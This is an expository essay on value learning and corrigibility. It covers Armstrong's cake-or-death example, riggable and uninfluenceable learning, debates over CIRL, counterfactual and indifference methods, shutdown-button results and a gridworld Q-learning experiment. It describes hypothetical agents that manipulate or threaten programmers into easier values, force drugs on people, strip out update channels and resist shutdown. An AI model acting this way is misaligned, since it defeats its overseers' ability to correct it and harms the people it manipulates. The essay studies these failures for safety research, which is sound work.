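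Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't true. When the child asks a parent about becoming a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer, the process can be uninfluenceable, unriggable but influenceable, or riggable, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of hearing "banker" from the mother | Chance of hearing "banker" from the father | The learning process |
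| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, with even odds on which career | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent answers independently, at even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

When the parents are sure to agree, the right career is already a fact about the world, and asking either of them reveals it. When they answer independently, there may be no such fact. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child would become certain that banking is right if it asked the mother, and that medicine is right if it asked the father. For both answers to reveal a fact about the world, banking and medicine would each have to be the right career in the same environment. The child's choice of parent therefore determines which career it concludes is right, even though it can't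 use that choice to favour one career.

The child can ask only one parent, so it would see the same answers with the same probabilities if the parents had secretly agreed beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues prove more generally that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable process, possibly with a different set of environments, that gives the agent the same observations with the same probabilities and the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes therefore lead to the same best behaviour.

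This makes the two properties nearly equivalent mathematically, but a designer shouldn't rely on the weaker one. Suppose the child finds its mother's diary and learns that she is 90% likely to say "banker". Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1, so asking her is now worth 9.1, while asking the father is still worth 5.5. The child can therefore rig its own learning process by choosing the mother. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the child would have learned just as much from the diary about what its father would say, and its choice of parent still wouldn't matter.

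The example of the parents also supports Armstrong's worry that his stronger condition is too strict. If two informants might disagree, a rule of believing whichever one the agent asks can't meet the condition, because *h* could be the fact that they disagree. Real informants often disagree, so designers would need a rule, set in advance, for combining their answers.

Values can be beyond the agent's influence and still be the wrong ones, as with the guard picked at random. Armstrong mentions a rule that makes stealing cookies wrong if and only if the galaxy contains an even number of pulsars, and no agent could influence the number of pulsars last year.

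Uninfluenceable learning also has a drawback for the people in charge. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it through the process itself while the agent is running. Designers who want to rule out rigging therefore have to settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Value learning was attractive because it left room to correct mistakes, and settling so much in advance gives up some of that room. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" and still easy to change.

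## Whether a correctly reasoning agent would behave this way

Several readers of Armstrong's posts objected that a good reasoner would never act like the cake-or-death agent. A Bayesian treats every relevant fact as evidence, so an agent that can predict the answer "cake" should conclude that cake is right before it asks. On their view, the thought experiment describes a badly specified agent rather than a general difficulty in learning values. *Cake, or death!* also attributes the behavior to a badly designed learning rule, so the two sides disagree mainly about how easily a competent designer would avoid the fault.

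### What a "world" includes

One reader of *Cake, or death!* understood the naive version but not the sophisticated one. Since the programmer says "death" in w2, an agent that has worked out that the programmer will say "cake" seems to have enough evidence to conclude it is in w1. The reply was that an agent that doesn't ask is in w3.

The reader then saw that the post used the word "world" only for what actually happens, whereas the reader had meant something that specifies what would happen under each strategy the agent might choose. On that definition, the example has only two worlds:

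- The programmer would say "cake" if the agent asked.
- The programmer would say "death" if the agent asked.

The agent is in one of these worlds whether or not it asks, because the programmer is already inclined to give one answer. An agent that predicts "cake" knows it is in the first world. If it stays silent, it bakes one cake and values it at 1, just as it would after asking, so it gains nothing by not asking. The reader concluded that the problem seems to go away, but could see the appeal of the other definition.

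The reader's definition comes from decision theories that leave the agent's own decision process out of its model of the world. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers complete models of everything outside itself but doesn't understand that something in the physical world produces its own computations, so it can't see why dropping a hammer on its own head would be a bad idea. For such an agent, a world consists of the laws of physics and the present state of the universe, and leaves out only what the agent will do.

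Redefining "world" solves the problem only if the designers also make correctness depend on the world alone and not on what the agent does in it. Otherwise, an agent that believes whichever of Happy Harry and Gory Gertrude it asks still determines which answer counts as correct by choosing whom to ask, even in a world that includes both of their answers.

Another commenter suggested a way to do this with several advisers. The agent would assign a probability to each candidate and revise it whenever its model of what the advisers would say changed, even if none had spoken.

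Using a different decision theory would not help either. Armstrong's rule weights each world by its probability given the action, as evidential decision theory does, and this method has a known flaw. Suppose a serious disease leaves people unable to punch themselves in the face. An evidential agent has a reason to punch itself, because doing so would be evidence that it is healthy. A causal agent avoids this mistake because it considers only what its actions cause. But it would still refuse to ask about cake and death, because under the original learning rule, asking does cause cake to be correct.

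### Whether a predicted answer is already evidence

Other readers made the objection without mentioning worlds. One participant in a 2014 discussion denied that an AI would want to hear "good" from a human whose verdict determined its values. The participant argued that if the AI is confident the human will say "bad", that prediction is already evidence that the AI shouldn't have acted as it did.

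Armstrong answered this kind of objection with the example of a child who takes a cookie without asking its mother. The child treats knowing what it would be told as different from being told. He agreed that this is a stupid way to reason, but he thought many children and adults reason this way and said that designers have to rule it out deliberately.

Whether the prediction that the mother will say "no" counts as evidence depends on what the child means by "wrong". If a theft is wrong when the mother disapproves of it, the prediction is strong evidence, and a child that ignored it would be a poor Bayesian. If a theft is wrong only once the mother has forbidden it, the prediction is not evidence about whether the theft is wrong now, and the child can use it only to keep the theft from becoming wrong.

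Another participant tried to treat uncertainty about values as uncertainty about facts. In this version, the agent always values what is yummy and dislikes what is icky, but is unsure which of these cake is. The participant asked why a value learner would reject bad news about the world when an ordinary Bayesian doesn't. This translation works if yumminess is a property of the cake, because an agent that can predict a reliable report about it already knows what the report would tell it. But if cake becomes yummy only when the programmer calls it yummy, the agent still has the same incentive to force the programmer's answer.

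The same discussion produced a design with a more obvious flaw. An AI scores the state of the world using a list of weights that a trusted programmer can change. The AI may find that the easiest way to get a high score is to change the programmer's mind and leave the world as it is. It might persuade the programmer that starving children are a good thing, or make threats until the programmer sets every weight to 999, including the weight on making threats. An AI that did this would be reasoning correctly, because it would have understood exactly how its score worked.

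### A true utility function, or an input field

A reader of *Proper value learning through indifference* compared value learning to science. Scientists don't doctor their data to confirm a hypothesis, because they couldn't use doctored data to find out whether the hypothesis is true. If there is a "True Utility Function" for the agent to discover, tampering with the evidence destroys information about what the agent is supposed to value. Learning honestly reduces its uncertainty, so it should expect to do better that way.

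The reader is right about an agent built that way. The table compares it with the original agent when the choice is between one cake and three deaths and the candidates are equally likely. In the right-hand column, the programmer's honest answer about which option is right is always correct.

| What the agent does | Worth if the answer settles what is right | Worth if the answer reports what is already right |
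| --- | --- | --- |
| Can't predict the answer, and asks honestly | 2 | 2 |
| Can't predict the answer, and stays silent | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Can't predict the answer, and forces "death" | 3 | 1.5 |
| Predicts "cake", and asks honestly | 1 | 1 |
| Predicts "cake", and stays silent | 1.5 | 1 |
| Predicts "cake", and forces "death" | 3 | 1 |

A forced answer gives the agent in the right-hand column no evidence. If it can't predict the honest answer, forcing "death" leaves it as uncertain as before, so it does better to ask. If it can predict the answer, it bakes a cake whatever it makes the programmer say. The two agents have the same options and starting probabilities, and they place the same value on an honest answer that they can't predict.

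Another participant replied that designers don't yet know how to build the agent in the right-hand column. A definition of the true utility function works only if the AI thinks it can't affect the thing defined, and writing such a definition safely would take a very advanced AI. For a young AI, it is much easier to define the utility function by the contents of an input field that its programmers control. The AI should update on what they type, but it can also affect what they type.

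Directing the AI at what lies behind the input field, instead of at the field itself, might not help. The reply gives the example of "the programmers' current intentions" and notes that the AI can affect those too. If an agent wears its programmers down or wins them over, it changes their intentions as well as what they type.

Designers could avoid this by defining the AI's goal as whatever the programmers intended at noon yesterday, but they would lose the ability to correct mistakes, which is what made value learning attractive.

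The reply also defines the agent's reach to include more than its physical effects. It distinguishes the agent's causal future, which contains whatever its actions can physically affect, from its "decision-theoretic future", which contains anything that logically depends on the output of its decision process. Suppose a programmer studies the agent's code on Monday, predicts how it would behave under each answer, and seals an answer in an envelope before switching it on. The agent's actions can't change the sealed answer, but if the programmer writes "death" whenever the code shows that the agent would wreck the laboratory after reading "cake", the answer still depends partly on the agent's disposition.

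The reader found the explanation much clearer after a night's sleep.

### A prior and an update rule are not enough

An agent that starts with even odds and revises them after each answer looks like a Bayesian learner. The coin on the rock, which the agent may turn over before it takes its last look, shows why this appearance is not enough. *Learning and manipulating learning* sets out the probabilities for four actions:

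| What the agent does | Expected later probability of heads |
| --- | --- |
| Doesn't look | 0.5 |
| Looks | 0.5 |
| Turns the coin to heads | 1 |
| Turns the coin to tails | 0 |

If the agent looks at the coin, it will become certain which side is up, but it can't expect beforehand that the side will be heads rather than tails. Turning the coin also makes the agent certain, and lets it choose which side to be certain of.

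According to the post, an agent that is still deciding whether to turn the coin to heads has no well-defined probability that it will do so, under any traditional form of decision theory. It therefore can't include that probability in its starting odds, as one might expect a proper Bayesian to do. The agent chooses by comparing what would follow from each action, so the fault can't be that it failed to predict its own action.

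Calling a process "learning" and giving it a prior and an update rule doesn't make it learning. The post compares this mistake to one from early AI research, when programmers named a symbol "happiness", linked it to a few other symbols and hoped this would give it meaning.

Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "learning". If the word covered only processes that the agent can't rig, the objectors would be right by definition. The post discusses this narrower definition but uses the broader one, because most people would call asking one's programmer a way of learning, and agents can easily rig that process.

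### Inferring what people want from what they do

The objection is strongest against methods that treat a person's preferences as hidden facts. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does. In the cooperative version, called CIRL, the machine and the person are partners in a game scored by the person's goal, which only the person knows at the start. CIRL is also called an "assistance game", and *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes it as the main proposal of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

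*(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) claimed that CIRL is open to the same manipulation as other methods. If the machine assumes that people are perfectly rational, and it can predict and manipulate what they do, it could force a person to confirm, by word or action, that the easiest goal to satisfy is the correct one.

#### Hidden preferences

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in the comments whether Armstrong had ever seen an implementation that would do this. He thought that anyone who tried to write one down would find it silly. In the usual approach, a person's preferences are fixed before the machine first acts, and they cause what the person says. The machine may be able to change what the person says, but this doesn't change the preferences it is trying to learn.

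Armstrong answered with the example of a delivery robot that doesn't know whether its owner wants a parcel at home or at the office. The office takes more energy to reach, and the robot loses points for using energy. If its program defines "the owner wants home delivery" as "the owner says 'home' when asked", the robot will force the owner to say "home" if it can. Christiano replied that it would be far more natural to treat the owner's words as evidence of what the owner wants.

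Christiano also argued that even a bad model would not produce the manipulation. Suppose the designers wrongly assume that people's statements about their preferences are always true, and the machine could easily make someone say that they like death. If the machine takes that statement at face value, it must not recognise that its own actions can produce it, so it has no reason to try. If it does recognise this, it won't treat a forced statement as evidence. He wrote that he could not construct any Bayesian agent that would manipulate people this way, unless its designers specified the update rule directly or made the preferences themselves depend on the machine's actions.

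#### Two models in one machine

A commenter posting as jessicata worked through a numerical example. A machine assigns a 40% probability that a person likes heroin. Giving the person heroin is worth 5 if they like it and −5 if they don't, and not giving it is worth 0. The machine assumes that the person will report their preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have already had the drug.

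Giving heroin straight away is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the machine would learn just as much from the person's answer without giving it, so it doesn't. An error in the machine's model of people happens to protect them here. The model puts the probability that a drugged person says yes at 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, but in reality almost anyone who has just had heroin might ask for more.

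The commenter then reconstructed a machine that would manipulate the person's answer. It has one model for predicting what people will do and a separate one for inferring what they want. Suppose the first correctly predicts that the person will say yes after being given heroin and no otherwise, while the second still treats the answer as 80% accurate in both cases.

| What the machine does | What it predicts the person will say | Probability it will then give to "likes heroin" | Worth to the machine |
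| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks first and respects the answer | No | 0.14 | 0 |
| Gives heroin, then asks | Yes | 0.73 | 2.3 |

The machine gives the heroin because it uses one model to predict the person's answer and another, which gets the meaning wrong, to interpret it. The commenter objected that this design contradicts the published work on CIRL and that nobody had recommended it. Christiano also found it odd to use two models, since a single model would normally include both the person's behaviour and the preferences behind it.

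Armstrong said he had something else in mind. His machine could conclude that people like heroin if somebody forces it on them, or if something else happens that always accompanies the forcing. The person's behaviour would then be perfectly rational, and the two models would agree. In the same way, a machine that assumes people are rational could point a gun at someone, order them to say they are extremely happy, and conclude that they enjoy being threatened.

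Christiano's argument seems right for a machine with a good model of how preferences cause behaviour. Like the agent in the right-hand column of the earlier table, it would gain nothing by forcing an answer. But he said that such a model looked very hard to build, and he was sceptical that it was possible. One difficulty is that several models can fit the same behaviour. In another example from jessicata, people might like apples, or might dislike them and irrationally act as if they liked them, and watching them could not show which. A participant in the 2022 discussion *is cirl a promising agenda*, who likes the method, wrote that we still lack a satisfactory model of how preferences relate to what a machine can observe.

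### A fixed goal that includes the answer

The argument resumed in 2020, when Rohin Shah pointed out that a CIRL game contains a true reward function from the start. A machine that plays the game optimally must be Bayesian about that function, so it can't rig what it learns. The post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* replies that a fixed reward function can produce exactly the same behaviour as rigging. The function for cake and death is

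R = I_cake × R_cake + I_death × R_death

Here R_cake counts cakes and R_death counts deaths. I_cake is 1 if the programmer says "cake" and 0 otherwise, and I_death is defined the same way for "death". The agent scores 1 if it makes one cake after hearing "cake", and 3 if it coaxes the programmer into saying "death" and then kills three people. It has no uncertainty about its goal and never updates it, so bad updating can't explain its incentive to get the programmer to say "death".

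Reward functions of this form would be hard to ban, because some of them describe things people want. A surgical AI might know that an operation would help a patient but be allowed to operate only with consent, so its reward depends on the patient consenting. The AI then has a reason to get consent, and its designers have to define which ways of getting it are acceptable. The value people place on food has the same form, since they value it when they are hungry and not when they are full.

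People's preferences can also change in ways they welcome. In another of the post's examples, someone feels sick at the thought of strawberries and correctly says they wouldn't enjoy them, but would come to love them after a few tries. Most of us would let an AI argue gently for the strawberries, but would object if it forced heroin on someone who would afterwards ask for more. The laws of probability don't distinguish between the two cases, so the designers would have to do so using their own judgements about persuasion.

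Shah replied that he had claimed only that an optimal player of an assistance game won't rig its learning relative to the prior its designers gave it. He said a bad prior or update rule can still lead to bad behaviour in other ways. The post's author accepted that he had misread Shah, and agreed that rigging can't occur when the prior concerns things the AI really can't influence. He added that many processes only appear to meet this condition, such as an even prior on cake and death that the agent updates according to what the programmer says.

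### An agent that only wants smiles

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* objected with the example of an agent whose reward is the amount of smiling it observes in its human teacher, and which is certain of this goal whatever happens. Nothing the agent does can shift its probabilities, so its learning process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable. Yet it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

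The commenter concluded that the mathematical property called "uninfluenceable" doesn't guarantee what its name suggests, and wanted further constraints that treat the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment. On this account, the problem can arise in any game where one party's reward depends on what another party says or does, not only in machine learning.

The smile agent has a bad goal, and no condition on learning would fix that. This explanation is less reassuring given the fixed reward function for cake and death. A designer could combine the riggable agent's two candidates into that single function and give it a probability of 1. The new agent would pass the test for uninfluenceable learning, but it would still coax the programmer into saying "death" and kill three people.

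Whether the agent forces its own answers depends on whether it can influence the event that determines the value of its results. It doesn't depend on whether the agent reasons correctly, or on whether its designers call that event evidence or part of the goal. If the event is a preference the programmer already has, a predicted answer is as good as a spoken one, and the agent gains nothing by forcing an answer. If the event is what the programmer says next, an agent that reasons well will see that it can choose the answer, and the better it reasons, the more ways it will find to do so.

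## Two ways to build an agent that gains nothing by steering

Designers can tie the agent's values to an event it can't influence, or they can let it influence the event but cancel whatever it would gain by steering. Armstrong has worked on both approaches.

### The answer in a world without the AI

Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual construction by adding a third instruction to their envelope example, in which the agent could write a future message itself but couldn't alter a past one. This instruction is to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had ever switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but what it writes is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there. Unlike the message from an hour ago, this one doesn't have to exist when the designers switch the agent on.

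The same method can make any learning rule uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy, a fixed course of action that the agent doesn't have to follow, and define the right values by what would have happened under it:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

- R is a reward function and μ is an environment, as before.
- π is the default policy, such as "stay switched off".
- h is a history that π could produce in that environment.
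- P(R | h) is the probability that the old learning rule would give to R after that history.

The agent imagines the default policy playing out and applies the old rule to the result. Its real actions appear nowhere in the formula.

Suppose the designers define the right values as what the programmer would have told a colleague at nine on Monday morning if nobody had switched on the AI. The agent works out that the programmer would have said "cake". It could coax the programmer into saying "death" on Tuesday, but three deaths would still be worth nothing to it, so it bakes a cake.

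The new agent also has no reason to wait until the programmer is tired. If the programmer is alert at nine on Monday and, as in the earlier example, would then say "cake" with probability 0.9, the agent gives cake a probability of 0.9. Baking without asking is worth 0.9, and learning exactly what the programmer would have said is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. An answer the programmer gives when tired can't be worth more than 1.2, because at best it is weaker evidence about what the programmer would have said on Monday morning.

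The agent with the incubators also loses its motive to steer. Suppose the designers draw one name from the 100 Harrys and one Gertrude, seal it, and define the right values as what that person would have said without the AI. The agent gives cake a probability of 100/101, so a cake is worth 0.99 and three deaths are worth 0.03. Creating 1,000 Gertrudes doesn't change who was in the draw, and asking Gertrude doesn't help because the agent already knows she would say "death". Only reading the sealed name would help. That would raise the agent's expected score from 0.99 to 1.02, so it would give up at most 0.03 points to do so.

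### What the designers have to specify

The default has to contain an answer, and an AI that hasn't been switched on can't ask for one. Under the original learning rule, a history without an answer leaves cake and death at even odds. If the AI did nothing by default and nobody else asked, the agent would keep its half-and-half values forever and kill three people whatever anyone told it. To avoid this, the default could have a colleague ask the question, as in the example above, or have the AI ask immediately. For the two guards, *Learning and manipulating learning* suggests using as the default what the truthful one would have said if the AI had asked at once.

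A default can be a poor way to behave and still be a good reference point. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a robot that is meant to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who wear them. It gives everybody a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. The fix is to reward it for serving people who *would* have a wristband if it followed the default of always checking ID. The robot doesn't have to check everyone's ID, which would annoy the customers. Extra wristbands no longer earn it anything, so it gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes are adults.

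The designers also have to define "asking" and "the programmer" in terms that a machine can apply to the world. Armstrong and colleagues note that this could require solving the symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect the symbols in a program to the things they stand for. If "the programmer" means whoever types at a certain terminal, and a visitor would have sat down there on Monday, the visitor's answer counts as the programmer's. The agent can't exploit this error by bringing in a visitor of its own, but it will still act on the visitor's answer.

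A real answer is also useful only as a guide to the answer in the imagined world, and the two may differ more as the AI changes its surroundings. If the odds start even and each real answer matches the counterfactual one 80% of the time, the agent bakes a cake with an expected value of 0.8 after hearing "cake", and causes three deaths with an expected value of 2.4 after hearing "death". Asking is worth the average, 1.6, which is only 0.1 more than not asking. If the answers match more than 50% but less than 75% of the time, the agent kills three people whichever answer it hears, so asking is worth nothing.

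For the same reason, the programmer loses direct control. According to *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards*, this construction is no use to people who want their actual instructions to control the agent. If a programmer changes their mind after seeing the AI at work, they give it only some evidence about what they would have said in the counterfactual world.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists counterfactual evaluation among the design conditions that remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward process. In a small trained example, the counterfactual agent avoided the mistakes the ordinary agent made.

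### Paying the agent to change its values

With the compensation term, the agent still follows the programmer's real answer. The term developed from an idea in *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A capable AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's values so that it would score the same whether or not the shutdown signal got through. He preferred this to making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the detonator, because he thought that planting a false belief in a very capable machine might have dangerous effects.

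*Proper value learning through indifference* extends this to changes of values, using the idea of a fair price. A donor gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks that Oxfam would do a tenth as much good with the money. If somebody else offers the malaria charity £9 a day, the donor can switch to Oxfam and lose nothing. A designer can pay an agent in utility instead of pounds. When its values change from u to v, its utility becomes

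v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

Here u→v is the event that the change goes through, and u→u is the event that something blocks the change and the agent keeps u. E(v | u→v) is the score the agent expects under v if it changes and then pursues v. E(u | u→u) is the score it would expect under u if it kept pursuing u.

In the cake-or-death example, u is the half-and-half mixture. An agent that kept this mixture would kill three people, so E(u | u→u) is 1.5 whatever the programmer answers.

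| What happens | Expected score under the new values | Subtracted | Added | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent hears "cake" | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The agent hears "death" | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The agent hears nothing | No new values | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The agent receives half a point for accepting "cake" and loses 1.5 points for accepting "death", so it has no preference among the three options. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) describes all such schemes as giving the agent the difference between what it expected before the change and what it expects afterwards.

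If coaxing the programmer into saying "death" lowers the score by 0.5 under both candidates, both E(u | u→u) and the total fall to 1. The original agent coaxed in this case because coaxing scored 2.5. The compensated agent doesn't, because the compensation cancels the gain from easier values and leaves only the 0.5 loss.

It matters which values are used to judge the expected result of the change. The first version in the 2014 post subtracted that result as judged by the *old* values, as the donor would. One cake is worth 0.5 by the interim values, so "cake" would come to 1 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 and "death" to 3 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, and the agent would still steer towards "death". The post gives a simpler reason to reject this version. If the new values were the same as the old ones except that every outcome scored 10 points less, the agent would behave as before but lose 10 points, so it would resist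 the change.

The agent still gains by baking cakes, because the size of the compensation is fixed when the values change. After "cake", the agent's utility is the number of cakes plus 0.5, so baking one raises it from 0.5 to 1.5. If the agent later finds a way to bake two, its utility is 2.5. Earlier compensation also carries over. If the programmer switches to "death" before the agent has baked anything, its expected utility is 3 − 3 + 1 + 0.5, which is again 1.5.

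Armstrong proved that such an agent acts purely on u until the change and purely on v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The proof assumes the agent can't produce unlimited utility.

#### A signal that almost always gets through

The term E(u | u→u) refers to something the designers don't want to happen. To give it a definite meaning, Armstrong sends the instruction to change through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. The 2014 post suggests 1 in 10^100. In practice the signal always gets through, but the agent can still calculate what it would do if the signal failed. The block has to be permanent because otherwise the programmer could repeat the instruction, and the agent wouldn't have kept its old values.

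Before the change, the agent behaves as if it expected the signal to fail, although it knows that this is almost impossible.

The randomness also matters. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies a version for a shutdown button, in which the payment for being shut down equals what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. In one example, a coin toss is worth 10 points to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the payment rises to 10, and the agent expects 10 points however the coin lands.

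Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. Blocking the signal at random prevents this particular trick. If the coin lands tails and the arm sends the signal, the agent has to consider what it would have scored if chance had blocked the signal. The coin would still have landed tails, so the payment is 0 and the agent gains nothing by using the arm.

### What a question is worth

Neither agent gains by steering, but they differ in how much they value an honest answer. The table applies when asking carries no penalty and the real answer matches the counterfactual one.

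| What the agent expects to hear | Agent | Worth of asking | Worth of silence | What it makes if it stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Cake" or "death", at even odds | Counterfactual | 2 | 1.5 | Three deaths |
| "Cake" or "death", at even odds | Compensated | 1.5 | 1.5 | Three deaths |
| "Cake", for certain | Counterfactual | 1 | 1 | One cake |
| "Cake", for certain | Compensated | 1.5 | 1.5 | Three deaths |

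The counterfactual agent meets the conservation condition, so it will give up as much as half a point to ask when it can't predict the answer, but it won't give up anything when it can.

The compensated agent would give up no points in either case. Even if it is certain that the programmer would say "cake", it will kill three people unless somebody actually tells it to change. It won't refuse to listen, but it won't call to ask if calling would lower its score by a thousandth of a point. The programmers have to volunteer the answer before it acts.

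One commenter on the 2014 post objected that compensation isn't value learning, since the AI just passively accepts the values people give it. Another participant argued in its favour that it gives an AI that takes its values from an input field some of the good behaviour of an AI that seeks a true utility function.

Here too, Armstrong suggests that designers could add a separate motive for learning. A bonus of 0.1 points for asking would make the compensated agent ask whenever it would lose less than 0.1 points by doing so, but the agent would ask just as readily when it could already predict the answer.

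*Learning values versus indifference* considers a compromise: adding points to the agent's scores to make all the answers equally attractive while keeping its desire to learn. In the example, adding two points to every score under u_c would make "cake" and "death" both worth 3. Silence would be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, so the agent would want an answer but have no preference about which one. But it would also give up half a point for an answer it already knew, and the answers would stay equally attractive only while its abilities stayed the same. The post reports many problems with the idea and leaves it unsolved.

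### What the compensated agent gives away

The subtraction that stops the agent from steering also stops it from protecting its future. Suppose the programmer is about to give the agent a new goal that awards one point for each pebble it moves, and it could move a thousand. Pebbles don't matter under its present values, but it would gain 0.01 points by those values if it buried them all under concrete today.

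- If it leaves the pebbles alone, its total after the change is 1,000 − 1,000 + 1.5 = 1.5.
- If it buries them, its total is 0 − 0 + 1.51 = 1.51.

It buries them, and it would do the same for a million pebbles. Armstrong accepted in 2015 that the agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. He called this a feature of the setup, because indifference requires it, but granted that it might be undesirable.

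The agent also plans as though its goal will never change. Suppose it values cake and can either bake one cake today or spend the day building an oven that will bake three tomorrow. It builds the oven even if it knows that the programmer will give it a different goal tonight, so it never bakes any cake.

Soares and colleagues proved a similar result for the shutdown button. In their example, an agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop safely when somebody presses the button, but it won't do this if it is even slightly inconvenient. If the machines can't stop, the agent expects a worse result after a shutdown, but the amount subtracted falls equally, so its score stays the same. They thought this fault would be hard to fix because it comes from the balancing itself.

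The machinery that updates the agent's values is also vulnerable. If the phone line to the programmer contains copper worth 0.01 points, the agent will strip it out, even though it has no wish to avoid the programmer's call. Armstrong conceded that the agent might not preserve its updating machinery and might build subagents without any, though he hoped a small change to the method could fix this. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* points out that an agent would also neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the corrective term in its reward.

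Compensation also doesn't settle which changes are legitimate. A commenter worried that an agent that doesn't resist its programmers wouldn't resist a saboteur either. The reply was that the agent is compensated only for changes made in specified ways, and would resist any others. The designers still have to specify those ways, and if they make a mistake, the agent has no reason to help them correct it.

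### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) keeps the idea of rewarding an agent for what its old goal would have achieved. The proposal lets the agent refuse any update to its goal without penalty. The new goal scores each action by its expected value under the old goal if the agent refused all updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent receives this score when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and considers no later rewards.

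Take the cake-or-death agent just before the programmer says "cake", with a bonus of 0.01:

| What the agent does | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Carries on and refuses the update | 1.5 |
| Carries on and accepts the update | 1.51 |
| Cuts the phone line first, at a cost of 0.1, and would accept any update | 1.41 |

The agent carries on and accepts the update. It gains nothing by coaxing the programmer, because its score is calculated as if it will ignore the answer. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept updates, whether or not any arrive, so it has no reason to provoke them. Like Armstrong's agent, it also has no reason to give anything up to ask a question.

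Hudson proves that the new goal doesn't reduce the agent's performance as long as nobody requests an update. The proof covers goals that don't include their own preservation as an end in itself. Hudson also argues that the method works for an agent that knows it is part of the world. Such agents were a difficulty for Koen Holtman's earlier proposal to cancel the expected effect of an update.

The copper in the phone line remains a problem, because stripping it would raise the old goal's score to 1.51 and the agent could collect the bonus as well. Hudson notes that disrupting the update channel has to leave the agent at least slightly worse off, and that an AI might still prevent a shutdown as a side effect of doing something else.

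Hudson adds a penalty for building subagents that resist correction, large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain by building one. The agent can also refuse updates on its subagents' behalf, so it loses nothing under the old goal by building correctable ones. This extension assumes the designers already know which actions create an agent that resists correction, and Hudson leaves a full definition of those actions to later work.

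## Experiments with trained agents

The cake-or-death agent calculates every total before it acts. Armstrong and colleagues also trained a much simpler agent that learns by trial and error, and it made the same mistakes. They trained it on a small grid version of the example in which a child asks a parent about banking and medicine.

### The grid and the two agents

The agent lives on a grid four squares wide and three high. It starts in the middle row, with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting square, and a stethoscope lies one square south. Reaching the money is worth 10 under the banker reward function, and reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward function. Both functions subtract 0.1 for every move. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object, walks into a wall, or has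 made ten moves.

Entering a parent's square counts as asking, and the agent adopts the first answer it hears. If it never asks, it ends the episode with a half-and-half mixture, under which the money is worth 5 and the stethoscope 0.5.

The agent uses Q-learning. It keeps an estimate of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation, and corrects the estimate whenever it tries the action. There are 36 situations, because the agent can be in any of 12 squares with any of three sets of values (banker, doctor or the mixture). The agent makes a random move a tenth of the time so that it keeps trying alternatives. Armstrong and colleagues ran the training 1,000 times for each setup and averaged the results.

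Armstrong and colleagues compared two agents. The standard agent learns its values only by asking. The counterfactual agent takes as correct whatever the mother would say if it walked straight to her, whether or not it does so. They count the mother's answer as the right one throughout, so the standard agent has two scores, one by the values it ends up with and one by the mother's answer.

| What the parents say | What the standard agent does | Score by its own values | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
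| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, each at even odds | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, at even odds | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

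### A pointless trip to the mother

When the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the counterfactual agent steps north and takes the money, scoring 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent first walks two squares east to hear the mother say "banker", then walks back and steps north to take the same money, scoring 9.5 after five moves.

The standard agent scores higher, by its own scoring, if it makes the trip. If it took the money without asking, it would keep its mixed values and score 4.9. If it asked the father, it would hear "doctor" and score 0.7.

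This matches the reversed cake-or-death example, in which the agent gives up points to hear an answer it already expects. The detour loses 0.4 points under the banker function and would lose the same under the doctor function, where the agent would score −0.5 instead of −0.1. The agent therefore sacrifices reward whichever function is correct, and it does so without any relabelling of the designers' rewards.

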